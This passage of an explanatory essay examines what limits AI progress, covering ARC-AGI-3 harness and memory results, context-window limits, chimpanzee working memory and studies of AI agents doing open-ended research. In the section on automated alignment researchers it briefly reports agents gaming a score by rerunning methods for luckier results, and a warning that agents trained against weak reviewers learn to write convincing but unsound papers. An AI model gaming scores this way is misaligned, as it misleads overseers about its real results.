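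Others argue that a faster mind would need far fewer experiments because it could think harder about each one. Eliezer Yudkowsky takes this idea to an extreme in his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, where he claims that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. It would still need evidence to choose between that hypothesis and others. In the number-guessing example, better questions removed most of the waiting, but no amount of thought could reliably identify one number in a thousand from only five yes-or-no answers.

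The laboratory project offers only limited support for this argument. GPT-5's suggestions about ingredients show that knowledge can point to promising experiments before anyone runs them. But the project still tested tens of thousands of mixtures, which OpenAI argues was necessary because single biological experiments are unreliable. A better scientist might have needed far fewer tests, but with robots available there was little reason to limit the number.

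Simulation could replace some experiments, as AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes already do, but it has to include whatever affects the result. Of the six best recipes in the Ginkgo project, the one that made the cheapest protein in small tubes produced the least protein in the robots' plates, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture. A simulation that ignored oxygen could have recommended the wrong recipe.

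Better thinking could reduce some of the delays in clinical trials, but not all of them. Amodei says that trials are often slow because the drugs barely work, and that the first Covid vaccines went through quickly partly because they worked so well. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so if a trial needs 1,000 patients to detect a certain benefit, it needs only about 250 to detect one twice as large. A system that designed better drugs would therefore shorten recruitment. But it couldn't show in six months that a drug prevents relapses for two years, unless doctors already had an early sign that reliably predicted relapses.

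Some delays depend on what people are willing to trust. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood quotes Demirer as saying that some bottlenecks in software are technical tasks people have to do because AI does them badly. Better AI could remove those bottlenecks, but an organisation can keep requiring approvals even when the machine is nearly always right. Sumner could accept a million new lines of code because he had extensive tests and could fix mistakes before a full release. A drug regulator has less room for error because harm to a patient can't be undone like a software release.

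## One model on ARC-AGI-3 with two ways of managing its memory

Much of the time in Bun's port and the protein project went to tests, reactions and approvals, which faster thinking could not shorten. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games for testing AI, has no such delays because each game changes only when the player moves. The games also require very little knowledge, so a player's result depends mostly on learning unfamiliar rules and remembering what has happened so far.

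The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. In September, the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that feeds a model inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

### Games without instructions

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, though not every game allows all of these actions. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. In one game, the player has to discover by trying things that the grid is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

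According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games use no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, movement and goals. The designers also tried to make every game new, and they considered two games too similar if one short program could solve both.

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, of which 25 are public. The official scores for commercial models come from 55 harder games that the foundation keeps private. Ten members of the public tried each game without having seen it before, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. So some people can solve each game, but a typical person does less well. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

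The scoring compares the number of actions the AI takes on a level, *a*, with the number a typical successful person took, *h*. The level's score is

(*h* ÷ *a*)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. An AI that takes 20 actions where a person took 10 scores 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, an AI that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40%. If it took twice as many actions as people on those three levels, it would score only 10%.

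Thinking does not count as an action, so slow thinking isn't penalized. A fast machine can't win by trying everything, because the foundation stops a run after five times the human number of actions. Brute force was more practical under the rules of a 2025 preview, which ranked programs by levels completed and used actions only to break ties. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) calculates that a program could take up to 96,000 steps in a single preview game.

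### From 0.5% in March to 62.7% in September

The best model in March, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Matching people on only the first level of a five-level game would score 6.7%, so the model rarely did even that. It could read faster than any person and knew far more than the testers, but neither advantage helped much when it couldn't work out what a new game required. But the designers had deliberately kept knowledge out of the games, so the result doesn't show how much knowledge helps in medicine or law.

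Opus 4.6 could at least understand the screen. Its score on a version of one game rose from 0.0% to 97.1% when it used a harness that researchers had built after studying a few of the public games. The researchers had supplied a strategy that the model could carry out but not find. The strategy didn't help on another game, where the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16% for that model on 24 July, and Astra reached 62.7% in September. The tests were not all identical. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation changed its prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, and did not retest six earlier models because of the cost. The new prompt probably explains at most a small part of a rise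 this large.

Practice with similar games might account for more of the rise. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the rules of one Witness game with familiar mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 therefore probably overstates how much the models had improved at learning something entirely new.

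### What each harness keeps

OpenAI was puzzled that Sol could solve open problems in mathematics and still play these games so badly. It found that the official harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its earlier moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each turn.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so if each cell takes one character, the record holds about 42 screens. One public game has a level that takes about 50 actions. On a level like that, the harness would drop the model's first moves before the model finished.

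OpenAI changed two settings. It preserved Sol's private reasoning from one move to the next, and when a conversation grew too long, it summarised it ("compaction") instead of dropping old messages. The size limit stayed about the same. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it wrote about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI stood to gain from a better score, but Chollet accepted the method. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general settings fair if they are available to every customer, but rules out a harness built for the benchmark.

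When Astra was released, the foundation ran both kinds of test itself on the private games. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: cost |
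|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 at low effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also warns against the popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

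Reasoning effort made a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the adapter, probably because Astra spent much of its reasoning with the Standard harness recovering what it had already worked out. This would also explain why, on the cases solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes) and were about 3.66 times as fast.

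### Why the gap is not a pure measure of working memory

The adapter changed several things at once, and nobody has published Astra's score with only one of them changed. The bottom row of the table suggests that retained reasoning can't explain the whole gap. If Astra does no private reasoning at that setting, there is none to retain, yet its score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. In that case, the handling of the game's history must account for most of the rise. Oddly, Astra also did better on the Standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little. Perhaps it wrote more of its working into its replies, where the harness preserved it.

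A second complication is that OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so the Standard harness removes something Astra had learned to rely on. A model trained from the start to write everything down might lose much less.

The comparison also wasn't designed to change memory capacity. In OpenAI's own test with Sol, the two setups had nearly equal limits but differed in what filled the space. Deciding what to put there takes judgement. Astra made up a compact notation for its notes, and one note recorded the turn, the player's position, the direction it faced and that it was carrying nothing. Choosing which of these facts to save requires understanding the game.

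The score is hard to convert into an amount of ability. Astra could get 62.7% by finishing every level with 26% more actions than people took, or by playing most levels well and failing the others completely. With the adapter, it scored so close to the maximum that a harder test might have shown a larger gap. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) goes further and treats any change to the information or actions available in ARC-AGI-3 as a different environment, even when the game is the same.

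Still, memory clearly mattered, because the model's parameters were the same in both tests. It also mattered more once a model was good enough to use it. In May, ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* listed a harness with memory and code tools at 5.2%. Sol with OpenAI's two settings reached 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra with the adapter never fell below 96% on the private ones. Noah Smith's claim that human-level reasoning gains enormously from a computer's memory fits Astra's results well, but reasoning seems to have been the bottleneck for the earlier models.

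Some harness makers dispute this. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claims that Opus 5 scores 99.95% with its harness, compared with the official 30.16%. If that harness contains no help specific to these games, Opus 5 could already reason well enough in July and mainly needed a better harness. But anyone can study the public games in advance, so a score on them would be weak evidence of a model's ability to learn unfamiliar ones.

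### Fewer moves than people, and the scores since September

With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Since thinking time isn't counted, this is evidence of how much Astra learns from each move rather than of its speed. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after machines could finish the games.

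The human testers had no scratch pad and attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session. They might have done better with a notebook and more time, so the result shows only that Astra outperformed ordinary people working from memory. Astra cost about $342 a game at the setting that scored 99.9%, whereas the foundation paid its testers roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

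Other companies have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October and, in November, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100.00%. The list gives one score per model without naming the harness. Its figure for GPT-6 is close to Astra's adapter score, so the newer scores probably also rely on the providers' own memory features. They shouldn't be treated as continuing the series that ended at 62.7%.

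The same list shows that skill at puzzles doesn't guarantee success in the games. Inkling 2 Small, made by Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, in which a model sees all the examples at once and works out a pattern. But it scored 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, where it has to choose what to try and keep track of the results.

Astra's success is also limited evidence of general ability. The foundation says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most other problems, so it is not claiming that Astra matches human intelligence in general.

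### How much of a long window a model can use

Beam AI, a company that sells AI agents, says Astra's context window holds 1.05 million tokens, enough for about 256 of the game's screens. That is far more than the four or so items a person can hold in mind, but a model can fail to use text that is in its window.

Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues tested this in *NoLiMa* (2025) by hiding a fact in a long text and asking a question that shared no important words with it. The text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might ask which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden and notice that the sentence about Yuki is relevant. GPT-4o, which has a stated window of 128,000 tokens, answered 99.3% of questions correctly with short texts but 69.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens. Most of the other models scored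 less than half as well at that length as they did on short texts.

A long input can hurt a model's performance even when the model finds the right information. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that models that could repeat all the relevant information exactly still did between 13.9% and 85% worse on mathematics, coding and question answering as the input grew. Performance fell even when the added length was blank space. The study is good evidence that taking in a text and reasoning over it are separate abilities, though its models are old by the standards of late 2026.

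Newer models are better at finding things in long texts. In February 2026 Anthropic reported results on a test in which a conversation contains eight nearly identical requests and the model has to reproduce the answer to one of them. With a million tokens of text, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%. The test mainly measures retrieval and the ability to keep similar items apart. Opus 4.6 scored only 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 a month later, so better use of a long text was not enough for it to learn the games.

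Progress hasn't been steady either. TNW reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor on a test of long-context reasoning by the company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI says a fuller context window can slightly impair performance, which is one reason it uses compaction.

Cost is another reason. A standard transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so *n* tokens require

*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

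comparisons. Going from 175,000 tokens to 1.05 million multiplies the length by six and the comparisons by 36. Developers have ways to skip some of them, and the rest of the model's work grows only in proportion to length, so the full bill rises less steeply. An agent may also send its whole history again with each move. If every move adds a 4,096-token screen, 100 moves produce about 410,000 tokens of new material, but the model receives nearly 21 million in total. Storing the results of earlier processing avoids most of that repeated work.

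Summaries are cheaper but lose information. The summarizer has to guess which details will matter later, and in ARC-AGI-3 a rule that seemed trivial on the second level may be essential on the sixth. The losses also accumulate. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a detail, the detail has about a 35% chance of surviving ten summaries. Astra's scores show that the losses were small in these games, where a few rules and positions contain nearly everything that matters. A long legal dispute or software project has many more details that could matter later.

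### Notes that outlast a game

The Standard harness carries notes forward only within a game, so what Astra learned in one game did not help it in the next. The human testers, who played about nine games in a row, could get used to the kind of puzzle the designers liked. Lasting memory would give a model the same benefit, and the model could share its notes with others.

*100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes a system in which agents write manuals for the games they play. An agent using GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the 25 public games. Agno, the company that released the system, reports that Google's smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 after reading that agent's manuals, up from 37.33 without them, and wrote a third as much text per game.

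These are the vendor's own figures, and a model with notes on a game is no longer facing an unfamiliar one. Still, shared memory let a weaker model perform almost as well as a stronger one, because it didn't have to repeat the stronger model's discoveries. This is a small example of how copying could let machines escape the burden of knowledge, and it worked through written notes, without retraining.

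Someone still has to make the discoveries that memory stores, and a manual for one game may be worthless in another. The harness that raised Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on one game left it at zero on the other. Lasting memory would be much more powerful if models could draw general lessons from many games and apply them to new ones, though that is closer to learning than to storing information.

### A chimpanzee's memory for numbers

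Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University, is the best-known animal case in debates about working memory. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported his results in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007). Five numerals appeared on a touchscreen for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them, and Ayumu had to touch the squares in numerical order. When the numerals were visible for 210 milliseconds, too briefly for him to move his eyes across the screen, he was right about 80% of the time, compared with about 40% for university students.

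Ayumu had practised with numerals for a long time and the students had not. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns (2009) trained two people on the task and found that they became about as accurate as Ayumu. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson (2010) reported that two students substantially outperformed him after enough practice. The samples are tiny, but they show that people can reach Ayumu's level, so the claim that chimpanzees have better working memory has little support. This weakens the argument, sometimes made from Ayumu's result, that working memory can't explain human dominance because chimpanzees have more of it.

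The argument against memory therefore loses its main premise, but this doesn't prove that a larger working memory put humans ahead. The task requires a player to retain a picture for a few seconds, whereas reasoning requires holding several ideas in mind and relating them to one another. Chimpanzees may be much worse than humans at reasoning this way. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2008 that they can handle only about two items at once. Part of his evidence was that some never learn to crack nuts, which requires combining a nut, a hammer stone and an anvil.

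If Read is right, a modest increase in working memory could have contributed to language and toolmaking, which would fit Bostrom's suggestion about machines with larger working memories. But human brains differ from chimpanzee brains in many other ways, and people also learn far more from one another, so comparing the two species can't show how much memory contributed.

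## AI agents set to do open-ended research

Unlike the ARC-AGI-3 games, research often has no fixed rules or definite goal. Researchers have to decide which experiment would answer a question, when to give up on an idea and whether a result is worth publishing. Two studies from the summer of 2026 show how much this matters. Both used Claude Opus 4.8, which has broad knowledge, works quickly and can run in many copies. It made little progress on two open-ended questions in one study, but its best methods beat those of experienced researchers in the other, where every idea received a score.

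### Two unpublished questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers had not yet been made public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The researchers who wrote them had spent months on the same questions and could judge the agents' results in detail. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit for experiments and full internet access.

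One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's parameters. The other was how to build an alarm for a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. The alarm had to sound when new data made the model less accurate, before anyone knew the right answers, and stay silent when the data changed harmlessly. It also had to use something distinctive about how this kind of model works.

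The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Before the study, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. During the runs, people stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

The original authors rejected both papers, scoring the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6. In the personality study, the agent picked five traits, such as "formal" and "cheerful", without a good reason. It trained the model on text full of words typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting such words, so the measure was partly circular. The agent also didn't show what its method could do that an existing one couldn't.

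In the alarm study, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent then proposed an alarm that closely resembled published ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but 0.60 on real ones.

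### Knowledge, memory or judgement

Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures. The table matches each to the ability that seems most responsible.

| Failure | Example | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudging what a publishable result needs | Drawing broad conclusions from small, hand-picked or artificial datasets | Judgement |
| Answering criticism without new ideas | Adding caveats instead of redesigning an experiment | Judgement |
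| Not starting again | Rejecting six approaches within 14 hours, then never returning to the search | Judgement |
| Misusing time and money | Leaving more than half of the model budget unspent | Knowledge of what an agent can do in an hour, and judgement |
| Losing track of instructions | Exceeding the page limit and ignoring rules on exploration | Memory |

Lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of this. Both authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas. The agents also had other AI systems review their drafts, and these reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, including the hand-picked traits. But the reviewers listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight.

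More speed wouldn't have helped much either. The agent working on personality planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both agents could have given a fresh copy the original question without the history of failed attempts, but they rarely did.

Memory is harder to rule out. The software bug forced the agents to restart with only their files and a short summary, 14 times in the alarm study and five times in the personality study. Each restart lost some context, but the two papers had similar weaknesses despite the difference in restarts. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a test in which several leading models could write down lessons from a complex board game but played no better after 30 attempts, so storing notes was not enough for them to learn from experience.

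Judgement is hard to separate from knowledge. Experienced researchers may recognise a weak experiment because they remember similar ones that failed. The study's co-authors disagree about the causes. Some see a lack of creativity, while others see faulty reasoning or an inability to let go of an early belief.

### A second model and other research tasks

To check whether the model or its software was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. It did better at finding a dataset with real changes, but again its experiments were too small to settle the question and it contributed nothing new. It also made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

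Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers had already chosen their own approaches and knew that AI had written the papers. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who helped lead the study, also wrote *AI as Normal Technology* and are known sceptics of runaway self-improvement. They disclose this and have released the reviews and most of the records for others to check. The agents also had to submit a paper, with no option to report that they had nothing worth publishing.

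Larger tests suggest that choosing a direction is only part of the difficulty. *Into the Unknown* (2026) asks agents to write a follow-up to each of 15 scientific papers, in a direction supplied by an author of the original paper. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), nine agents made 135 submissions, and none passed all three stages of grading. Only 21 passed the stage on research integrity, which checks, for example, whether the reported numbers match the recorded results. An AI judge did the grading, and missing any one requirement that counted was enough to fail a stage.

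When agents choose their own research questions, their work can be sound but unoriginal. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI reviewers gave five such papers average marks of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of 20 reviews, they rated the main answer as partly predictable from the study's design. Human experts might have given different marks.

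### Ten alignment failures with a clear score

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported much better results with the same Claude model in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The work came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They asked agents to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, flattery and invented facts, in small language models. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one processor and shared the results.

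Several benchmarks measured each behaviour. If a perfect score is 1, the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves on one benchmark is

(new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

Raising a score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, which favors even improvement across benchmarks. With two benchmarks, closing half of each gap gives 0.5, while closing 90% of one and 10% of the other gives √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3.

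The agents found methods that reduced all ten behaviours. The gains carried over to benchmarks the agents had not seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. A check for lost abilities ruled out large declines in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following, but it could miss smaller ones.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas and submitted 30, covering seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%.

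Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck probably inflated it. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. The successes on unseen benchmarks show that the improvements were real, but the comparison was still unfair to the human researchers.

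### How a score replaces judgement

The agents could use the score to make several of the decisions that the agents in the Kirgis study got wrong. A low score showed that a method had failed, however well an agent could defend it, and a high score showed which method to develop further. Because each trial was short, a poor choice wasted little time. Each attempt also began in a fresh session with a file of earlier results, so the agents didn't have to keep track of one conversation for two days.

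People had already made some of the hardest decisions by choosing what to measure. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. A clear score can also encourage cheating. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them the agent had run the same method again, hoping for a luckier result.

Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups reached similar scores on benchmarks that people had chosen. This is good evidence that agents can choose promising methods when they can test them quickly, but little evidence of how well they can choose a research question.

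The study also tested the system with parts removed. On flattery, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap when they could read one another's results and 17.1% when they couldn't. In a separate comparison, removing the initial literature review reduced the figure from 29.4% to 20.7%. Shared results and stored knowledge therefore both seem to help. But each version ran only once, and the complete system's score differed by six points between the two comparisons.

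The agents also came close to professional results on a larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model, and raised its score on a behavioural test to 65%. The released version scored 72% after Anthropic's full training. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, had reported in April that agents outperformed human researchers on another task with a clear score, training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it.

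### OpenAI's research intern

AI companies already divide research between people and agents. On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. No outside group has confirmed OpenAI's figures.

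By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work the company gives agents rather than how many researchers they could replace. The unused hours and weak papers in the Kirgis study show that running time is also a poor measure of useful work.

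Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The figure excludes failed tasks and doesn't distinguish between the kinds of help the agents needed, so supplying a missing password and correcting a mistaken experimental design might each count as one intervention.

High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI says that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. This fits the view that judgement is the scarce ability. But researchers may do the planning themselves because they enjoy it or don't yet trust the agents with it, so the small share of planning in the agents' writing can't show how well agents would plan.

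### A lasting shortage or a temporary gap

Those who think judgement is scarce can point to the contrast between the two studies of Opus 4.8. The agents had knowledge, speed and the ability to be copied in both, but they did well only when they had a score showing which ideas worked. The studies differed in other ways, including the difficulty of the questions and the length of each trial, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, it is hard to attribute the rejected papers to a shortage of facts or computing time.

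Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, argue that a failure shows only what a particular model could do on a particular date. They note that the length of tasks agents can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster recently. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real scientific work, Opus 4.8 scored 10% and GPT-5.6 Sol 22%, while the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 53% and 65%, according to their developers. The tasks involve work such as analysing data and running simulations, so they test the ability to carry out research more than the ability to choose what to research.

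Gusev and Bernal Neira also cite *ScientistTwo* (2026), a Google system that used Opus 4.8 for its coding and experiments. Its developers report that it improved on the published method in 86 of 107 problems, and nine human reviewers rated a sample of its papers about as highly as accepted conference papers. This suggests that better software can get much more out of the same model. But each problem came with data and a program to score the results, so the system had the kind of help the agents in the Kirgis study lacked.

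Whether training on longer projects will close the gap depends largely on finding a reliable way to score open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a good AI reviewer could drive rapid progress, because developers could train agents to satisfy it. The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft of two bad papers, which is encouraging, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have done the same. In *MLReplicate* (2026), automated reviewers accepted 10 of 37 papers by AI research systems, and human experts were much more critical of those 10.

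*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that training against an unreliable reviewer would leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. An agent might learn to write a convincing paper without learning to recognise a good experiment. Developers could instead reward agents for results that other researchers later confirm and use, but that feedback might take months or years.

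Narayanan doesn't claim that the gap is permanent. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) quotes him as doubting that AI can rapidly improve itself "simply by hill climbing at scale", meaning by repeatedly raising a fixed score. It also quotes him as "very open" to the possibility that the limits on judgement and creativity could shift quickly.

Gusev and Bernal Neira's own experiment shows why it may be hard to tell when that has happened. They gave agents a field or topic, papers and computing tools, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation and physical science. The researchers have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, but they don't know how much of the work is new or useful. They estimate that a full review would take them months.
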